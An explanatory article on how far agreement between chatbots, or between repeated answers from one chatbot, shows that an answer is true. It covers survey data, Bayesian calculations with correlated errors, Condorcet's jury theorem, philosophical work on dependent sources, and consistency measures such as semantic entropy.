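# Agreement between AI chatbots as evidence that an answer is true

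## Why people check one AI answer against another

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Most of their answers are right, but the wrong ones read much like the right ones. Many people who cannot judge an answer themselves ask the same chatbot again, or ask a different one, and take agreement as a sign that the answer is true.

Suppose a man with no medical training takes tablets for high blood pressure and wants to know whether he can also take a common painkiller for his back. A chatbot tells him that a few days' use is safe. He presses "regenerate" to have it answer again and gets essentially the same answer. A chatbot from another company also tells him that a few days is safe. He has now seen the same answer three times in about two minutes, which gives him some reason to think that the first was not a fluke. But chatbots can make the same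 error, and he can't tell from their agreement alone whether these have.

His situation is common. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. In the same poll, 44% had little or no confidence that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. A second chatbot is free and available at any hour, while a doctor can be expensive or hard to reach. In an earlier KFF poll, 19% gave the cost of seeing a doctor as a major reason for turning to AI, and 18% gave the lack of a regular doctor.

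### How common the habit is

Many people can easily consult a second chatbot. In *Americans and AI 2026*, the Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 US adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. About a quarter of adults use Gemini and 44% use ChatGPT. Since only half use any chatbot, these groups must overlap, with roughly a fifth of adults using both.

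How many people check one chatbot's answer against another's is harder to establish. The most directly relevant figures come from two company surveys, both of which rely on what people remember and choose to report. The marketing firm Clear Spark Digital surveyed 2,127 US adults for *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), and the analytics software vendor Databox surveyed a little over 100 business users for *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026). Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) instead observed people's behavior in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each, let them consult anything they liked, and used a browser extension to record which pages they opened.

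| | Went back to the same chatbot | Went to another AI | Went elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Spark Digital | 41% ask it follow-up questions | 15% | 72% use Google; 46% check the chatbot's sources |
| Databox | 15% re-ran the same prompt | 37% | 23% reworked the number from the source data |
| Yazan and colleagues | 40% sent it at least one message | 41% opened at least one AI page | 68% opened at least one other page |

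None of the three samples represents the general public. Clear Spark Digital recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and only 2.4% of its respondents had never used AI to find information. Since Pew found that half of adults use no chatbot, Clear Spark's respondents seem to have been unusually keen users. Databox sells a product meant to solve the problem its survey describes, and its 37% is about forty people. Yazan and colleagues' participants agreed to install tracking software, earned a small bonus for each correct answer, and faced questions that the researchers chose because chatbots tend to get them wrong. All of this probably encouraged checking, yet only 18% to 25% of the participants opened an AI page on any single question. These results suggest that between one in seven and two in five chatbot users consult another AI at least occasionally,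 with the higher figure more likely at work than at home.

In the press article *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, Woollacott (2026) reported research by the survey company GWI in which UK business leaders described using one AI to fact-check another. AI is an everyday tool for 81% of those leaders. They still turn to a second AI even though 56% of them have made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

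Surveys disagree widely about how often people check AI answers by any means, so every self-reported number here calls for caution. Clear Spark Digital found that 17.4% of AI users always verify and about 12% rarely or never do. F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026), from a security-software company, put the "rarely or never" group at 35.5%. In the survey behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to signal how factual a chatbot's answers are, 94.7% check some of the time, 39 people never do and 14 always do. Those 53 people are the remaining 5.3%, which implies about 1,000 respondents, of whom between 1% and 2% always check. Yet when *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) asked users which kinds of output they "always verify", 68.0% ticked factual content. People seem to take "always" to mean "when it matters", and 38.9% of respondents in *When Should I Trust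 This?* did say that high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check.

The ranking of methods is a little more consistent between the two sources. Looking things up online ranks first among Clear Spark Digital's respondents and is one of the three most common checks in *When Should I Trust This?*, along with reading the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users have written. Comparing several chatbots is not among those three.

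A web search, though, may no longer avoid AI. Google now places AI-written summaries above many of its results, and to give participants in their experiment a plain web search, Yazan and colleagues had to link to a special Google tab that omits them. Six in ten US adults told Pew that they read such summaries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found, across six countries, that only a third of people consistently click through from AI search answers to the sources, while 28% rarely or never do. Someone who checks ChatGPT on Google and stops at the summary has unintentionally asked a second AI, but a survey will count that person under "Google". The 15% in Clear Spark Digital's survey therefore probably understates how often one AI answer ends up confirming another.

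Some people also use chatbots to judge other sources. Across the 45 markets surveyed on this question, 33% of people who get news from chatbots ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

What people hope to get out of all this is clearest in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Afterwards they asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Many found it hard to explain what had made them suspicious beyond a feeling that an answer sounded wrong. They were much clearer about what had made them pick an answer, and the commonest reason was that several sources agreed. (People tend to give such agreement more weight than it deserves, for reasons that belong to a later section.)

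Participants who opened more AI pages got more questions right, whereas opening ordinary web pages made no difference. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking with other AI tools can be a sound strategy, but two details in their results weaken that advice. First, the advantage appeared only in comparisons between participants. A given participant did no better on the questions where he or she opened more AI pages than usual. That pattern would appear if careful people both consult more AI tools and answer better, even if the tools don't help. Second, the researchers had arranged for the chatbot to be wrong on half the questions. Opening AI pages was associated with higher accuracy on the questions where the chatbot was right, but they found no significant relation where it was wrong, which is where a check is most needed.

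A rougher test by Databox suggests the same thing. It gave respondents an AI-written business summary containing three planted errors, along with the underlying data. Only 5% found all three. Respondents who habitually rework numbers from the source caught nearly three times as many errors as those who habitually ask another AI. This is weak evidence at most, because there were few respondents and they sorted themselves into the groups.

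### How a chatbot produces an answer

What a repeated answer can show depends partly on how chatbots are trained. Each chatbot runs on a model, the trained system that produces its words. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. The model learns many facts this way, along with mistakes that the text repeats often enough. People or other models then score its answers, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A rater who does not know the truth can reward an answer for sounding right. Companies also use much of the same public text, so their models do not start from separate bodies of knowledge.

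A trained model generates each answer piece by piece rather than retrieving it from a stored list. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the answer, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each complete answer is one sample. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely piece, and at higher values it picks less likely pieces more often.

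A single model can give different answers to the same question. Yazan and colleagues used this to get one right and one wrong answer to each of their questions, sampling OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Some samples gave the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, which goes back to a 2001 study. Others gave Asian elephants, the subject of a better-known 2006 study. A user who got the elephant answer first might have got the correct one by pressing "regenerate".

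The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers to many of the questions were reliable and accurate, with clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases. For most questions, then, a user who asks again should expect much the same answer, even without knowing whether it is true.

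A model's training stops at some date, and the model has no information about later events unless something supplies it. With retrieval, a chatbot searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds, which can greatly improve its answers about recent events. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* tested six commercial chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with multiple-choice questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting, which was too recent to have been in any model's training data. The best three chatbots answered between 93.7% and 95.6% of the questions correctly.

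Retrieval also makes the answer depend on what the retrieved pages contain. The GPT-4.1 chatbot in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues had web search and still gave the wrong answers the researchers wanted. One of their questions was which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. The most recent statistics point to Colombia, but Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries ranked Venezuela higher. Two chatbots that rely on that entry will agree on Venezuela because they share a source.

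A chatbot's name does not reliably show which model it runs on. Microsoft launched its Copilot chatbot on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so two brands need not mean two models. Conversely, the consumer group Which? compared two Google products, its search summaries and its Gemini chatbot, and reported in *Can you trust AI?* that they work differently. In a separate test of false claims, even the specialists at Full Fact could not tell which version of Gemini the public was using, so they tried three Gemini models through Google's channel for software developers. Google objected that these models were out of date and that its own website had "consistently debunked" the same claims.

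### Four ways of checking

People use the phrase "double-checking with AI" for at least four activities, which differ in the input the model is given before it produces the next answer.

The man with the painkiller asked the same chatbot again when he pressed "regenerate". Unless the chatbot had switched models in between, he got another sample from the same model for the same question. A follow-up such as "are you sure?" also counts as asking the same chatbot again, but the model then continues from text that includes the first answer and the user's doubt. Clear Spark Digital's 41% ask follow-up questions, while Databox's 15% re-ran the prompt.

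When he typed his question again into the other company's chatbot, it answered without seeing the first chatbot's answer, so it could not copy that answer or defer to it. The two chatbots may still have learned from the same text or found the same web page.

He might instead have pasted the first answer into the second chatbot and asked whether it was correct, which takes no more effort. The second chatbot would then be judging a proposed answer instead of answering a question about a drug. Many people would call these the same thing, but a chatbot can do well at one and badly at the other.

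Polling means asking several chatbots, say five, the same question and going with the majority answer. Each may answer without seeing the others' answers, as in the man's second attempt, but the user now relies on a count in which every chatbot gets a separate vote, even if three of them run on the same model.

The available figures mostly don't make these distinctions. Clear Spark Digital's phrase "asking a different AI tool" could mean getting a blind second answer or asking the tool to check the first one. Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people opened but not what they typed there. The man's three matching answers are two samples from one model and a blind second answer from another chatbot, so they come from at most two models.

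## How much an agreeing second answer is worth

The man with the painkiller question has a first answer that he cannot judge and a blind second answer that matches it. How much more he should now trust the first one follows from Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time is right four times for every time it is wrong, so the odds on any one of its answers are 4 to 1. When a second chatbot agrees, the odds change like this:

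new odds = old odds × P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given that". If the fraction is 12, the second answer makes the odds twelve times better, and if it is 1, the odds don't change.

How much agreement is worth depends nearly entirely on the bottom of the fraction, which is how often the second chatbot would repeat the first one's mistake. People who are reassured by agreement are usually thinking about the top, which is how often the second chatbot would agree with a right answer. If two chatbots are each right 80% of the time, the top must be between 0.75 and 1, whatever their errors look like, while the bottom can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

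For the same reason, frequent agreement doesn't show that two sources depend on each other. Good sources often agree because both are right. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett (2019) imagines two students who each answer five out of six questions correctly, and points out that they must agree at least two-thirds of the time. He therefore defines independence relative to the truth. Whether we suppose that a claim is true or that it is false, learning what one student believes about it should not change the probability that the other believes it.

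### A worked example

Suppose two chatbots answer a question that has four possible answers, only one of them right. Each chatbot is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and a chatbot that is wrong is equally likely to give any of the three wrong answers. If the first answer is right, the second chatbot agrees 80% of the time. If the first answer is wrong, the second chatbot agrees only 6.7% of the time, because it must also be wrong (20%) and give the same wrong answer (one chance in three). Agreement is therefore 12 times as likely when the first answer is right, which raises the odds that it is right from 4:1 to 48:1, and the probability from 80% to 98%.

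Now suppose each chatbot is still right 80% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The correlation raises the share of questions that both get wrong from 4% to 10.4%, by a formula given later in this section, and the share that both get right from 64% to 70.4%. If the first answer is right, the second chatbot now agrees 88% of the time (70.4 out of 80). If the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 52% of the time (10.4 out of 20) and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, so it agrees 31.2% of the time. The fraction falls from 12 to 2.8, the new odds are about 11 to 1, and the agreed answer is right 92% of the time.

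| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 704 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 62 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 42 |
| One right, one wrong | 320 | 192 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98% | 92% |

An agreed answer is thus wrong about 8% of the time instead of 2%. The correlated pair also agrees more often, on 766 questions instead of 653, so a user would probably find it more reassuring. The correlation alone would lower the share of agreed answers that are right from 98% to 95%, and the shared wrong answers alone would lower it to 96%.

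Even so, 92% is a good deal better than 80%. Agreement between these correlated chatbots removes more than half of the user's risk of error. (Where the two differ, the first answer is right less than half the time in either column.)

The man with the painkiller gains less because he asked a yes-or-no question. It has only one wrong answer, so two chatbots that are both wrong always agree. If their errors are independent, the fraction is 80% over 20%, or 4, and agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 94%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, agreement raises it only to 87%. Agreement on a date or a sum of money can be worth more, since two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same figure.

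The correlated figures are plausible. Kohli (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The paper also cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

### When agreement lowers the odds

Two chatbots' errors can have a correlation of 0.4 without either copying the other, because both find the same questions hard. Suppose that 15% of questions are hard, that each chatbot gets only 20% of those right but about 91% of the rest, and that on any single question the two err independently. Each is then right 80% of the time overall, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.4. More than 90% of the questions they both get wrong are hard ones.

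Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, builds a model of this kind with a whole range of question difficulties. It needs three measured quantities: the average accuracy of the chatbots, the correlation of their errors, and the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that the others also tend to give. Liu uses these to derive the "shared-error floor", the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer, so that comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. The formula reproduces the 62 questions in the table. By the same formula, a third agreeing chatbot with the same accuracy and correlation would raise the 92% to about 95%. Three chatbots with independent errors would reach 99.8%.

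Liu measured the floor at 0.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where wrong answers vary widely, 3% on graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% on a general-knowledge test with ten options per question. His panel answered fewer than half the questions in the last two tests correctly, well below what such models usually manage, so the sizes are only a rough guide. Agreement between models is still useful evidence on average. Liu found that it picked out correct answers better than the majority of one model's repeated answers did, with a clear advantage on the harder mathematics.

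But a user is asking one particular question, and it may be one that chatbots tend to get wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) warn in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a model's average score on a benchmark is not its probability of getting a particular item right. On the question about animals that recognise themselves in a mirror, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave the correct answer, dolphins, and sometimes a better-known one, elephants. Suppose that two chatbots each say dolphins 30% of the time, elephants 60% of the time, and each of two other wrong answers 5% of the time (these figures are invented). The first chatbot's answer then has a 30% chance of being right.

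If the first answer is right, the second chatbot agrees 30% of the time. If it is wrong, the first chatbot most likely said elephants and the second probably will too, so the chance of agreement is 52%. The fraction is now 0.58, which is below 1, so agreement lowers the probability that the first answer is right from 30% to 20%. A third matching answer lowers it to 11%. A user who doesn't know what kind of question this is will start from the chatbot's usual 80% and raise it when the second chatbot agrees.

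A second chatbot's agreement makes an answer less likely to be true whenever that chatbot is more likely to repeat a wrong answer than a right one, which requires one wrong answer to be popular. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that a consensus can be strong and wrong only if it forms around one specific wrong answer, because errors spread over many answers never add up to strong agreement. The errors it measured were concentrated. When a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer typically made up between two-thirds and three-quarters of all the model's wrong answers.

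Such questions seem to be a minority in practice. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 models on radiology questions and found that correct majorities typically included 88% of the models, a larger share than incorrect majorities did. It also identified four questions on which consensus was high but robust correctness was low.

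### False agreement and its upper limit

The rise in joint errors from 4% to 10.4% can be calculated for any pair of sources. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, have pairs of models judge the same claims and speak of false agreement when both accept a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

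false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is how often both sources would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is what correlation adds. In the worked example, the terms are 0.04 and 0.064. Their sum is the share of cases in which both sources are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, every such case is a false agreement. On a question with several wrong answers, the rate of false agreement is the sum multiplied by the share of joint errors that match, which is 60% in the example.

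Two sources cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so false agreement can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates. Gorbett and colleagues give the case of one model that errs on 10% of claims and another that errs on 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better model errs only where the weaker one does, the figure is 5%. That is a tenfold difference between pairs with identical accuracy, and a user who knows only the two accuracies can't tell where in that range his own pair lies. (The correlation in this case cannot go above 0.69, because the weaker model must make some errors that the better one doesn't. A correlation of 1 is possible only when the error rates are equal.)

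The same quantities give the share of the better source's errors that the other source exposes by disagreeing. This share is 1 minus the ratio of false agreement to the smaller error rate. On yes-or-no questions, two chatbots that are each right 80% of the time expose 80% of each other's errors if their errors are independent, but only 48% if the correlation between their errors is 0.4. The share is zero when false agreement is at its upper limit.

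How often two chatbots are both wrong depends on their error rates as well as the correlation between their errors, so a more accurate second chatbot can make up for a less independent one. Suppose the first errs on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If the second also errs on 20%, with a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on 7.2% of questions. If the second errs on only 10%, both are wrong on slightly fewer questions, 6.8%, even with a correlation of 0.4.

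### The jury theorem

The idea that consulting more chatbots must bring more certainty has a mathematical basis in the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. If the members vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is right more often than a single member. Its accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows (by two at a time, to avoid ties). If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three and 98% in a group of nine.

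If the members are right less than half the time, as on the mirror question, the majority in a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Later versions of the theorem don't require members to be equally accurate. Chatbots fail the independence condition. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a study of how different models of voting represent dependence, correlated errors can reduce the majority's advantage or even reverse it.

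The majority answer of several chatbots can be right less often than each chatbot is alone. Suppose three chatbots answer ten yes-or-no questions. All three are right on four of them. On each of the other six, only one chatbot is right, and each chatbot is right on two of the six. Each is then right 60% of the time, while their majority is right 40% of the time.

Correlation between voters usually reduces the benefit of taking a majority. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves for one standard model of correlated votes that the accuracy of a majority of three falls steadily as the correlation rises, from Condorcet's value for independent voters at 0 to the accuracy of a single voter at 1. If three voters are each right 80% of the time and their correlation is 0.4, their majority is right 82% of the time. The paper also tested Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on predictions about shares, where the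 correlation was an extreme 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy.

The accuracy of a vote of three depends on how often all three are right together, as well as on the correlation between pairs. With the treacherous questions described above, the correlation is again about 0.4, but a majority of three reaches 84% instead of 82%. A majority of a thousand such chatbots would be right on practically all the ordinary questions and wrong on practically all the treacherous ones, so its accuracy would stop at 85%, five points above a single chatbot's. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which fitted a model of dependence to the votes of 28 language models, states more generally that if errors remain positively correlated once the right answer is fixed,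 some error persists however large the committee becomes.

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, expresses this loss as a number of votes. Take k sources whose errors have an average correlation of ρ between pairs. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, the share of them that is right varies from question to question with a variance of p(1−p)/k × (1+(k−1)ρ), where p is the accuracy of each. For n independent sources the variance would be p(1−p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would carry as much information:

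effective number of votes = k / (1+(k−1)ρ)

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.39, three models count as about 1.7 independent votes and nine models as about 2.2. As the number of models grows, the number of votes approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here, so no number of models with this correlation would equal three independent ones.

The count is useful for comparing groups, but it doesn't translate directly into confidence in an answer because it doesn't measure how accurate the models are or whether they tend to give the same wrong answer. It also treats every pair alike, although two chatbots that run on the same model will usually be much more similar to each other than to a third.

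Complete agreement in a large group can be a warning sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a unanimous group of K independent advisers is right with probability 1/(1+(q/p)^K), where p is the chance that an adviser is right and q the chance that it is wrong. If twenty such advisers are each right 90% of the time, their unanimous answer is practically certain to be right. But they would be unanimous only 12% of the time, and 61% of the time there would be at least two advisers on each side. Someone who keeps getting twenty matching answers is either asking very easy questions or consulting advisers that are not independent, and cannot tell which from the agreement alone, or whether the shared answer is right. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén makes a similar argument about human experts. He thinks that, for a layperson, a consensus with a few dissenters, such as the 97% of climate scientists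 who attribute recent warming partly to human activity, is often stronger evidence than unanimity.

### Can a source that follows another add evidence?

Philosophers have argued over dependent sources for more than two decades. The debate was originally about human sources, and the answer depends on the fraction at the start of this section.

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice could check which of them more experts agree with, but Goldman raises two cases against simply counting. In one, a guru has followers who adopt his every opinion. In the other, a person hears a rumour from one source and then from three more, all of whom accepted it uncritically. In both cases the additional people who agree seem to add no evidence, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

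Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, X the guru and Y a follower. Hearing that X believes H multiplies the odds on H by one ratio, the probability that X would believe it if it were true over the probability that X would believe it if it were false. Hearing that Y believes it too multiplies them by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

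When X believes H, a blind follower believes it too, whether H is true or false, so the top and bottom of the ratio are both 1 and the odds don't move. Goldman then shows that the ratio can be 1 even if Y doesn't always follow X. Y might follow X 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the figure is the same whether H is true or false. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or may hear X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and agree only after answering them.

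A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. Goldman gives the example that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, their greater number would not give a novice reason to side with them.

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of people who agree is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle. His main example, which Alves and Posselt recount in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate, is a meteorologist whose many followers know nothing about the weather and believe whatever he or she forecasts. But the followers may be good judges of meteorologists, in which case their choice of this one is a reason to trust the forecast. Coady objects that Goldman's proof rules out this possibility by assumption. He still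 thinks Goldman's principle is partly right, and uses the economics of information cascades to show how. In a cascade, people set aside their own information and follow earlier people, so the agreement of many may rest on what the first few knew.

Jennifer Lackey attacked the principle again in 2013 by distinguishing two kinds of dependence. In autonomous dependence, a person judges whether her source is reliable, watches for signs of error, and compares what she hears with what she already believes. Lackey argues that this person's agreement counts even if her belief rests completely on the source's word. Someone who merely parrots a source adds nothing. In Lackey's view, that is because such a person isn't forming beliefs rationally, so a principle about independence isn't needed to explain it.

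Barnett's reply concerns a student called Chad who copies an exam answer from another, Beth. Suppose Chad checks what he copies and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. His agreement is then evidence that the answer is right, as Lackey says. He always agrees when Beth is right and agrees half the time when she is wrong, so the fraction is 2. If Beth's accuracy is 80%, as before, his agreement raises the odds that her answer is right from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%. But if Chad never changes an answer, and we know this, the fraction is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence.

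The same reasoning applies to Coady's followers. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 60% of the time. The listener should then be 75% confident in a forecast of a cold day. If people follow only good forecasters, the first follower raises that to 90% by showing that the forecaster is good. The second follower adds nothing, and neither would the first if the listener already knew the forecaster's record.

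Goldman's condition still holds, because it is arithmetic and none of these cases contradicts it. Coady and Lackey are right that a belief can come entirely from someone else and still meet the condition, which the guru example makes easy to overlook. But this applies only to followers who choose or check in a way that could have gone otherwise, and only to the extent that the listener didn't already know the outcome, so it doesn't justify simply counting how many people agree.

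Barnett's other main case is the most relevant to chatbots, because nobody in it copies anyone. Millions of people determine the sex of chickens by the way they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They may each have discovered the method separately. If they all say that a chicken is male, a listener should still be only 90% confident, because once one of them has given a verdict, the others are certain to give the same one. For Barnett, beliefs are dependent when one could have predicted them from each other in advance. Two models trained on much the same text can be dependent in this sense even if neither has seen the other's answers, and their agreement would not reflect any autonomy they had in Lackey's sense.

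The debate also leaves open what a listener should assume when he knows nothing about how his sources are connected. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that the listener should treat them as independent until he has evidence that they aren't. Goldman rejected this because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, and a novice can know this. Chatbot users have at least as much reason to reject it, because different companies' chatbots are trained on much of the same text.

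A user needs to know the source of the correlation as well as its size. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe three reasons two doctors' diagnoses might match: the doctors may have used the same test results, spoken to each other, or had similar training. All three can produce the same correlation but have different consequences for what a patient should believe. Dependence can also be useful. If a patient isn't sure whether a measuring device works at all, repeating the test on that device can be more informative than testing once on each of two devices, because getting the same result again suggests that the first was not random noise. However, repeating the test cannot reveal an error that the device makes every time.

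## Asking the same chatbot again

Asking a chatbot the same question again can catch some errors, but not those it repeats in every sample. Each answer is a random draw, so some wrong answers are unlucky draws that probably won't come up twice. Others come up nearly every time because the model gives them most of the probability.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot five times what year the bridge in a small town opened. If the model learned the right year from many pages, almost every answer will contain it. If it never learned the year, it will often give one anyway, and the year may change from one answer to the next. But if a popular page got the year wrong and dozens of others copied it, almost every answer will contain the same wrong year. The user therefore has a good chance of noticing if the model never learned the date, but he can't tell from the repeated answers whether a date it did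 learn is correct.

### Regenerating and opening a fresh chat

Pressing "regenerate" mostly just makes the model redo its random draws from the same text, which includes the question and everything said before it. If the man with the painkiller mentioned earlier in the conversation that his neighbour takes the same two drugs without trouble, that remark will be part of the text behind every regenerated answer.

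A fresh chat leaves out the remark if the user has switched off any memory feature that carries over details from old conversations. If an answer stays the same under "regenerate" but changes in a fresh chat, something in the earlier conversation probably influenced it.

That influence can be large even when the model gives the same answer every time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that an open model from Alibaba answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the added context showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis. The 30 matching answers had shown only how the model responds without misleading context.

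A user can also ask again another day. By then, the company may have updated the model or a web search may find different pages, so a different answer may not be due to random sampling alone. Full Fact counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Its ten-week test, published in October 2026, covered questions ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. In one of the few clear failures of consistency, a model abandoned a coherent answer.

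Some of the other weaknesses described in that report could easily recur each time a user asks the same question. Several models gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current. A user in Scotland who gets the English rule five days in a row has consistent answers that don't apply in Scotland.

Asking again after a correction appears online does not always help. In a separate test of false claims, Full Fact (2026) found that multiple models gave misinformation about fake content both before and after Full Fact published articles about it.

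### How researchers measure consistency

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced a method called self-consistency. They had a model work through the same problem step by step many times, then took the most common final answer, ignoring the working. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method works because correct solutions all reach the same number, while mistakes in arithmetic mostly lead to different ones.

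Wang and colleagues used a majority vote to get better answers, and it worked. Other developers later began to use the size of the majority as a measure of confidence, so that an answer found in 45 of 50 samples would count as more reliable than one found in 20. This second use of self-consistency is the one that matters to someone pressing "regenerate", and it needs separate evidence.

Counting final answers doesn't work for a longer text, such as a biography. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales at the University of Cambridge presented in 2023, generates several more answers to the same request and measures how well they support each sentence of the original. A birthplace that recurs in all of them gets a better score than a prize that appears only once. The method needs no outside source, so a user can do a rough version of it by regenerating the biography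 a few times and seeing which dates and names stay the same.

A team at the University of Oxford, Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal, published the best-known refinement in *Nature* in 2024. They call it semantic entropy. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a set of possibilities is, and "semantic" means that the method compares what answers mean instead of how they are worded. For the question about the bridge, it would go like this:

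1. Ask the model the same question ten times and keep all ten answers.
2. Have a second model sort the answers by meaning. "It opened in 1911" and "The opening took place in 1911" go into the same group. Suppose that six answers mean 1911, three mean 1921 and one means 1912.
3. Turn the groups into shares, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (The full version of the method also uses the probability that the model gave each answer. A simpler version just counts, as here.)
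4. Multiply each share by its logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign.

With logarithms to base 2, the calculation is

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3

This is about as much uncertainty as there would be among two and a half equally likely answers. If all ten answers meant 1911, the result would be 0, and if they gave ten different years, it would be 3.3. Users of the method pick a threshold between the two and treat any result above it as a sign that the answer is probably wrong.

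Sorting the answers by meaning is essential, because ten differently worded sentences would score 3.3 on wording alone, even if they all gave the year as 1911.

When the method was new, Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* reported that it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with about 10 percent more accuracy than earlier approaches, such as having a model double-check its own work. According to the article, the Oxford team designed it to detect "confabulations", arbitrary wrong statements caused by the randomness of generation, rather than errors caused by bad training data or faulty reasoning. If ten answers all give the same wrong year, their semantic entropy is 0, the same as if they all gave the right year.

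### How often a consistent answer is wrong

How much reassurance consistency gives therefore depends on how many of a model's errors repeat when it is asked again. The largest direct test is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which analysed 265,000 responses that 53 members of a graduate computer-science course had collected for an assignment. They put each question to a model 50 times. Half of the material came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and half from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, mini and nano.

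Ding measured self-consistency as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer. Across twelve combinations of model, instructions and test, the correlation between this share and whether the answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. More consistent answers were therefore more likely to be right, but the relation was weak. It was stronger in mathematics than in science for every model. This is to be expected, because wrong guesses are less likely to match when the answer is one of a thousand numbers, as in the mathematics test, than when it is one of four letters, as in the science test.

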